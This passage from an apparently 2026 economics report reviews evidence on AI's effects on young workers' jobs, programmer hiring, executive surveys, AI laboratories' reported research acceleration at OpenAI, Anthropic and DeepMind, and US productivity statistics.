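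These findings are compatible with the payroll data because young workers in exposed jobs are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's sample in November 2022, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so they held about 4.2% of all jobs. A 21-point gap in growth between those jobs and less exposed ones equals 0.9% of total employment, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A difference that small is easy to miss in a national total, even if AI caused all of it and nobody found other work.

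SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that the unemployment rate had risen 0.77 percentage points since 2022 for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for those in the least exposed. But official surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so such comparisons leave out graduates who have never worked, the people whom weaker hiring affects most.

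Job advertisements give conflicting signals about hiring. SIEPR found little sign that AI had reduced them in highly exposed occupations. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, shows that demand for the most exposed roles has fallen relative to the least exposed since October 2022. It also shows employers posting more advertisements for each person they hire. Part of the reason may be that AI lets firms write advertisements with almost no effort, so they post jobs they have little intention of filling. The number of advertisements could then hold steady while hiring falls.

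### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, among either younger or older workers. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a difference may still appear later. The payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, follows new graduates by the subject they studied, wherever they end up working. Among those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell 5 percentage points and earnings fell 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. A computer science graduate who works in a shop earns less than she would have as a programmer, but her lower pay doesn't affect the average programmer's salary. This probably explains much of the difference between the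 two American results.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from an investment firm, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found almost the reverse of the payroll findings. They estimated that real wage growth fell 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and was not significant for top earners. AI is a doubtful cause, because service workers are not the heaviest users of chatbots. Many low-paid Americans also had unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, so slower growth afterwards could be a return to normal. The result is not evidence that pay has fallen for programmers.

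### Writers, translators and designers

Employed writers and translators are harder to track than programmers because there are few of them. Neither occupation is among the 50 largest in either of the two most exposed groups in the payroll sample. A monthly household survey includes even fewer of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found its figures very noisy when they split workers by both age and occupation.

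Among the neighbouring occupations large enough to appear, marketing and public relations specialists are in the most exposed group and graphic designers are in the next. Young workers lost ground in both groups, but these results are averages across dozens of occupations and might not hold for designers or marketers. The Danish study is more direct evidence because it surveyed journalists and marketing professionals, but it covers only the period to the end of 2024.

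Among occupations that involve writing short, routine texts, customer support has the best evidence. In the October 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab shows noticeable declines in employment of support workers up to age 30 and growth at every older age. Support was also where novices had gained most from an AI assistant. Both findings are consistent with firms using the gain to answer the same number of customers with fewer new recruits.

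Staff writers may have lost less work than freelancers, because a staff writer also interviews colleagues, checks facts, gets text approved and knows what the company can't say. But there is too little evidence on staff writers to test this.

### Why firms hire fewer young programmers

The first version of the payroll study showed that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Yesha Sivan. The October 2026 update still shows a large fall for this age group, modest falls for the next-youngest group and growth for older developers.

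In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) take a broader measure, using a household survey and occupation descriptions to identify jobs that involve a lot of programming. These jobs employ about 3.7% of American workers, and their growth has nearly halved since ChatGPT's release, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Crane and Soto found that slower growth in the industries that employ programmers does not explain this. The number of programmers has kept growing, but something specific to the occupation seems to have changed around the end of 2022.

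AI is one possible reason firms hire fewer young programmers, but several other things happened to programmers at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test some of these by leaving out all computer occupations, which hardly changes the gap for young workers (19.0 points instead of 19.3). Leaving out technology firms lowers it to 16.6. This is good evidence that the gap extends beyond programming, but a test that leaves out programmers can't show why firms hire fewer young ones.

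Higher interest rates are a possible explanation for the shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and many software firms rely on investors, who provide more money when rates are low. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the payroll results, but the sensitivity measure uses rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The timing is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the shortfall continued to widen after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

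Occupations exposed to AI did well when office work moved online during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The fall had undone the boom by the end of 2022, and it continued for about another 17 points. A correction for over-hiring explains the first 13 points, but it should have ended once the boom was undone. The correction among programmers could have lasted longer, however, because technology firms may have had a larger boom to undo than other employers.

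Until 2022, American firms could deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable profits in the year they paid it. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth deductible in the first year. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers had made no money, yet it could deduct only $100,000 and owed tax on $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025. If the tax rule had been the main cause of the fall in young programmers' employment, that employment should have begun to recover over the following year, but payroll data up to October 2026 show no sign of recovery.

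Offshoring and remote work may explain part of why young workers in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground. A job that people can do from home can often move abroad, and beginners may learn less when their colleagues are not in the office. But young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that need someone on site, such as bank tellers and receptionists, so offshoring can't fully explain their losses. It could still matter for programmers, who can work from anywhere, although US tax law discourages it by making firms spread the deduction for software written abroad over 15 years.

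Researchers disagree about whether AI or remote work explains weaker junior hiring. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in online career profiles and job advertisements that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data and found that the link with AI remained, while the link with remote work disappeared. Since the method was the same, the difference must come from the data, and perhaps from how each team defined a junior worker.

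Some of the weakness in programming jobs also began too early for AI to be a likely main cause. ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, although Crane and Soto's count, which covers a wider set of jobs, still shows growth. The AI tools of 2023 were mostly autocomplete, with gains of about a quarter in trials, and many programmers had not started using them. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom are more likely causes of that early weakness. Both had faded by 2025, when agents spread and young workers' position got worse, so AI probably accounts for a larger share of the recent shortfall, but nobody has yet measured how large.

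### Whether cheaper software needs more programmers

As the Jevons paradox suggests, cheaper software could lead to more programming jobs. TPRI (2026), a technology policy group at Boston University, argues that this has happened before, as better tools brought lower prices, new products and more developers. In the simplest case, where programmers are the only cost and firms pass on all savings in lower prices, the effect is

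new employment ÷ old employment = A^(ε − 1)

Here A is the factor by which output per programmer rises, and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is above 1, employment grows. Suppose each programmer finishes 14% more work, which is close to the latest estimate for firms with coding agents. Employment then rises by 14% if ε is 2 and falls by about 6% if ε is 0.5. A tool that doubled each programmer's output would double employment if ε were 2 and cut it by 29% if ε were 0.5.

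The argument fits the growth in jobs for experienced developers but is weaker for beginners, because the formula treats all programmers as one group. If a senior developer with an agent can do what used to take a senior and two juniors, there could be fewer jobs for juniors even if demand for software rises. Flat use of new apps also suggests that demand for some kinds of software may not grow much, however cheap the code becomes.

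Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, treat programming as a test of the wider predictions about jobs, because AI is further ahead there than in other professions. On the evidence up to late 2026, people who already have programming jobs have done well, while those trying to get their first one have done badly. Firms may not notice the harm to themselves until the 2030s, when they will need today's juniors as experienced reviewers.

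## What companies and AI laboratories report about their own gains

Payroll records don't show how much more staff produce with AI, so economists have asked executives, most of whom report little gain so far. The companies that build AI report much larger gains in their own research. These gains matter because, if AI speeds up the development of better AI, its small effects elsewhere today are a poor guide to the next ten years.

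### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI, most often to write text, then to make images and other visual content. But 89% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. This is roughly what we would expect if firms mostly use AI for text and images, which make up a small part of most firms' costs.

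The executives expected larger gains over the following three years. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%, whereas American employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The productivity forecast works out to a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, which is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate, somewhat less than Aghion and Bunel's, and far below the growth of 10–20% a year that Amodei has described. American executives forecast a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75 points a year.

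Executives know their sales and headcount, but they have to guess what these would have been without AI. If AI saved a firm 0.3% of its hours, most executives would honestly report no change. Many also have little experience with the tools, since those in the survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The survey ended in January 2026, before most firms had much experience with that year's coding agents, so its results for the past three years are already somewhat dated.

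Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives in late 2025. The executives estimated how much AI had raised output per worker, and also how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees, which let the researchers calculate a second productivity figure. For 2025 the direct estimates averaged 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones (at least 500 employees), while the calculated gain was only about 0.6%. For 2026 the executives expected output per worker to rise by about 3%, but the gains calculated from their revenue and headcount forecasts were 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at large ones.

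Baslandze and colleagues think the gap comes mostly from delay, because a firm may work better for some time before it sells more, and from better quality that revenue doesn't yet reflect. They compare it with the productivity paradox of earlier technologies. The executives may also overestimate the gain, as METR's developers did when they felt 20% faster but were 19% slower. The survey method could also partly explain a difference of about a percentage point, because executives chose from bands and the researchers counted everyone who chose "1 to 5%" as 3%.

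Low spending helps explain why the gains are small. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. That is $20 to $30 a month, about the price of one chatbot subscription. Most of the money goes to subscriptions, services and training, and the most common reasons for not investing include doubts that the technology is ready and a lack of trained staff. A firm can buy subscriptions without changing who does what, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads, that change is the slow step.

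The same executives expected AI to cut total American employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%, with a margin of error from about 260,000 to 740,000. Large firms expected to shrink and small firms to grow slightly. Half of the executives wrote that AI would replace no roles, 44% described some replacement, and the rest were unsure. Executives most often named clerical jobs, such as data entry, as work that AI would replace. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, which covers a smaller survey of firms around St. Louis, also found that most expected little or no change in staffing over the next year and were using AI to get more done with their existing staff.

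In *AI and Productivity*, Kalyani, Ozkan and Sullivan (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. They found sentences about productivity by keyword and sorted them with a language model. AI came up in 15.6% of these sentences in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.5% three years earlier, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. But about 95% of the sentences about AI concerned future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences.

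If those proportions held in late 2025, AI came up in about one in six sentences about productivity but only about one in thirty sentences about productivity gains that firms had already made. Executives have a reason to sound hopeful about AI when they talk to shareholders, and a company that had already cut its costs with AI would be keen to say so. The scarcity of claims about present gains is therefore more informative than the rise in mentions.

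### Three firms that replaced people

A few companies have reported gains from using AI. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, confirmed in January 2024 that it had cut about a tenth of its contractors, partly because AI could do some of the writing and translating. In April 2025 it announced 148 new courses. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said that the company had taken about 12 years to develop its first 100 courses and about one year to make nearly 150 more.

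That is about 18 times as many courses a year, but Duolingo made the 148 new courses by adapting a shared base course for speakers of different languages. This made the seven most popular languages it teaches besides English available to users of all its interface languages. Some of the gain came from reusing material in this way, which the company could probably have done without generative AI, though more slowly. The number of courses also doesn't measure how many more people learned a language.

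Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, cut the time to solve a problem from 11 minutes to less than 2, and would add $40 million to that year's profit. The comparison of times probably overstates the assistant's advantage, because a chatbot is most likely to finish the simple chats and leave the difficult ones to people. At Alibaba, where human agents still handled the chats, those who used an AI tool shortened their chats by only about 4%.

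In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It had permanently automated much of its routine work but found that it had gone too far in automating the rest.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had misjudged whether it still needed the jobs.

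These cases are probably not typical. Companies announce savings but seldom announce failed trials, so the bank's story became public largely because a union contested it. All three companies replaced people in writing, translating or answering routine questions, the tasks where AI did best in the experiments.

### Agent hours and lines of code

AI laboratories should gain more than other firms, because their researchers spend much of their time on code, know the tools well and can use models that nobody else has yet. But the laboratories also sell these tools. The Next Web made this point about an OpenAI paper on how the company's own employees use its coding agent, Codex. All the numbers in the paper came from OpenAI, including its report that the legal team generated 13 times more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in June 2026 than in November 2025.

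Token counts measure activity. Other figures measure task success (how often an agent does what someone asked) or model progress (how quickly the laboratory's models improve). Activity is the easiest of the three to count but the weakest evidence of a gain, because an agent can use many tokens without achieving anything.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Fortune, 2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But the figure measures only how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the total.

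OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than the gains in these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottleneck and computing power would also limit progress. Its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since early 2025, but the company also had much more computing power. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. One of the better signs of a real gain is that researchers posted fewer requests for technical help from colleagues, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because agents were solving the problems.

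Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what this implies for the speed of research, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. His simplest formula is

speed-up of a researcher = (rise in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding, which gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity of substitution between code and other research work from 0.5 to 2, because he starts from the extra code that people actually merged. If code were a poor substitute for the other work, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code would have required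 coding to become far more than eight times faster.

The formula treats every line as equal to a line written before AI. Kwa doubts this himself, because AI's code is longer and some of it, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project, is barely useful. He gets about 1.8 to 2.1 times after adjusting for longer code, using a rough estimate from METR's first trial, and for larger gains on unimportant code. His best overall guess is about 2.5 times.

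Data from GitHub suggest a lower figure. Developers there who started using interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines of code, almost the same rise as at Anthropic, but made only 2.1 times as many commits. If commits measure useful programming better than lines of code do, and the same pattern holds at Anthropic, Kwa's formula gives a research speed-up of about 1.45 times from an eightfold rise in code. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's engineers are full-time professionals and most of the GitHub developers were not.

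### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came closer to measuring useful work. Published on November 18, it estimated how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

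The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run means checking a stream of numbers for signs of trouble, while serving code has to work quickly and reliably with a large existing system, similar to the mature projects in METR's first trial.

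Doubling an agent's success rate can far more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, delegating it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher must do the whole task themselves if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher saves about 11 minutes on average. At 46%, the saving is 53 minutes, nearly five times as much. Even a failed attempt may leave something useful, so the real savings are probably larger at both dates.

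These success rates have weaknesses. OpenAI had no timings of people doing the same tasks by hand, so it estimated how long each would have taken. In the September report, an AI system judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. They may have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have given agents harder work as their trust grew, which would understate it.

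In September, OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the half year before that report, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The work is also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day is $600,000 a year, more than most researchers earn. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price, but an outside firm would have to subtract the full price from any saving.

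### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR has the best evidence on model progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026, on an assessment inside Anthropic that took the equivalent of 2.5 people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

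The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's results on many tests. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models depend less than others on training for the tests.

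METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. On a simple reading, if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for all developers, whose progress is 1.4 times as fast. People still do the most important parts of training a model. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to these parts on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

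Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping competitors. The published scores alone give weaker support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on models that only Anthropic has. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work.

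METR sells no AI, and its only payment was free use of Anthropic's models for the assessment. But it depends on companies for access, and it admits that it could lose future access by criticising the redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic has incentives to report both high and low figures. A fast pace impresses customers and investors, and the company filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. But its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, so a lower figure can spare it a difficult announcement. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document said that passing this factor was plausible,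 and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### How much faster the researchers work

A company's models can improve twice as fast only if its researchers work much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not sped up. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

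Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. New methods in turn need both researchers' labour and experiments, which use computing power. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become

2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

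as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and they now use them up sooner. Cotra therefore suggests that each researcher at Anthropic may work about ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for every day outside. Cotra stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

The safety research group Redwood Research estimated the same quantity from different evidence in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It made this low-confidence guess in April 2026, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain.

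| Date | Source | Speed-up of Anthropic's researchers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic's staff | 4 times | Median answer in a survey |
| April 2026 | Redwood Research | 1.55 times | Judgement |
| July 2026 | Kwa | about 2.5 times | Rise in merged code |
| November 2026 | Cotra | perhaps 10 times | METR's estimate of model progress |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's staff | about 12 times | Informal reports |

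The models improved a great deal between March and November, so some of the rise is probably real. But the March and April estimates differ by a factor of about 2.6, and staff gave the highest figure in both spring and November. In a May 2026 review, METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

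Cotra also infers the speed-up of labour from the overall acceleration. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times instead of 2, the same steps give a much smaller speed-up of labour. If AI helps mainly with running and analysing experiments, it may save computing power as well as labour, and a doubling would then not require researchers to be anywhere near ten times as fast. Cotra's most dramatic conclusion, that a simple extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year, therefore depends on several uncertain steps.

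Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The material that Anthropic removed includes most of the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to a summary of the report by the news site Decrypt, DeepMind's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and a larger organisational effort.

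On November 29, however, The News International published an interview in which one of DeepMind's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His remark is hard to reconcile with the report, which deserves more weight because it gives measurements. AI may also be helping DeepMind's researchers a good deal without raising the pace, if it only makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. Either way, DeepMind's index gives no sign that the acceleration at Anthropic has spread to the whole industry.

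Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's everyday work and marked the answers by hand. It published the results on November 17. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if one AI is to check another.

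Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. This matters for METR's main estimate, which uses Anthropic's version of that index. If models with similar scores can differ by 17 points on real work, a rise in the score may not bring an equal rise in useful work. Epoch's test is small, and its own staff set the standard and marked the answers, so the marks may partly reflect its house style. But Epoch doesn't sell models, and it had the rare advantage of knowing exactly what it wanted from each task.

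### From the laboratories to other firms

The laboratories' reports are still the strongest evidence for an intelligence revolution. Explosive growth depends on a research loop that faster AI researchers can set off, unlike cheaper product descriptions. METR's assessment is the first detailed outside evidence that part of this loop is working, and the rise in OpenAI's success rates also supports this.

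But the reports concern a few companies whose conditions are unlike anyone else's. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, while the median small American firm planned to spend $357 per employee in all of 2026. AI research is also unusually easy to automate, because it happens mostly on computers and researchers, unlike hospitals or building firms, get a test score within days that shows whether a change has helped.

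Faster progress in models would also only partly benefit other workers. In Merali's second trial, each year of model progress cut the time that consultants, analysts and managers needed for a task by about 8%. If models improved twice as fast and that relation held, the time would fall by about 15% a year. That would be a large change for office workers, but much less than a doubling of their output, and checking, approval and demand could still limit how much it raised their firms' sales. Agents may bring larger gains than Merali's chatbots did. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues forecast a productivity gain of 1.4% by about the end of 2028. If AI progress in the laboratories spreads quickly to ordinary firms, the actual gain should be well above that.

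## National productivity statistics

American executives' revenue and headcount figures imply that AI raised their firms' output per worker by about 0.6% in 2025. A gain that small is hard to detect in national statistics, which move by more than that for other reasons. But American productivity has been growing faster than before the pandemic, and economists spent much of 2026 arguing about whether AI is the cause.

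According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The bureau had first estimated the rise at 2.1%. The table compares the new figure with those for longer periods, using the bureau's data and rough averages from *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), a speech by the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

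| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| Postwar decades to the early 1970s | about 3 |
| Mid-1990s to mid-2000s | about 3 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but only at about its average rate since 1947. Quarterly growth also varies widely. It was 0.3% at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 4.9% in the third. Williams notes that forecasters took years to recognise each of the last three sustained changes in the trend, including the computer boom of the 1990s.

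### Which boom to compare it with

Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute the American productivity surge of 1995 to 2004 mainly to the country's role in the global computer industry. Economists who think AI's gains are on the way cite the surge as a precedent, because computers were common in offices for years before productivity sped up. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI is unlikely to match that surge. He points out that it was the only burst of fast growth since the 1970s and soon faded.

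In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in July 2026, the economist Philip Luck thinks the current productivity figures look like those of 2009. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose because working hours fell faster than output. From 1995 to 2000, productivity rose as output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. The latest data are still closer to the post-recession pattern than to the 1990s, since output grew 2.6% over the year and hours only 0.2%.

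The heads of AI companies compare AI with the industrial revolution, which was slow at first. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British income per person grew only about 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800 and about 0.5% a year from 1800 to 1830. Growth reached roughly 1% a year after 1830. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830 and that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year in the 1850s and 1860s.

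A technology can therefore transform a country while barely moving its growth rate for sixty years. This helps defend AI against weak productivity figures, but it doesn't support Hassabis's expectation of a change ten times bigger and perhaps ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. British income per person roughly doubled between 1760 and 1870. Doubling in a tenth of that time, 11 years, would require growth of about 6.5% a year, nearly three times the long-run American rate for output per hour.

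### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, argued in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%. Higher output with fewer workers than previously counted implies higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and said the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

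A few days later the first official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth came in at 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated that productivity had grown about 1.9% in 2025. Its other explanations for the rise were that stricter immigration policy had removed many workers from low-productivity industries such as construction, which raises the average, and that firms were using fewer temporary workers.

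Revised official figures then gave Brynjolfsson's view more support. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 but did not change its output estimates, which raised estimated productivity. Imas, who had written that AI's gains were not yet visible in national data, now saw signs of them. So did Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who had been sceptical. He cited the revised data and the growing number of studies of individual businesses. Productivity was 2.8% higher than a year before and 2.2% above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic.

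The next revision cut the 2.8% to 2.5%. Productivity grew 2.1% in 2025 as a whole compared with 2024, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*. These revisions are as large as most estimates of AI's contribution, so a single release is a weak basis for changing one's mind.

Sceptics also looked at total factor productivity (TFP), which removes the effect of extra capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of working people and machines harder. This version grew only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%, according to CSIS. Fortune (2026) described a similar gap and noted that labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in the mid-1990s, at the start of the internet boom.

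Luck's explanation is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since cut back. If so, working hours should have slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff, and Luck found that they did. None of the six measures of AI exposure he tried predicted which industries slowed their hours or where productivity had sped up by 2024, the last year with detailed industry data. This is good evidence against a large AI effect before 2025, but it doesn't cover coding agents, which spread later.

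*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that by July Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Furman expected growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. In November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) saw the beginnings of a small gain from AI but called the signs "debatable and not large". Three days later, the Federal Reserve published a staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, who had finished most of their analysis in June. They judged AI's effect on national productivity small so far and thought the recent pickup came mostly from developments before generative AI spread, but they expected large and lasting effects eventually.

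The two camps are now closer than the headlines suggest, because nobody in this dispute finds a large effect in the data up to late 2026. A simple calculation gives a sense of the possible size. Generative AI was involved in 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. If it makes those hours 15–30% more productive, the extra 1.6 points of use add

1.6 × 0.15 to 1.6 × 0.30 = about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points

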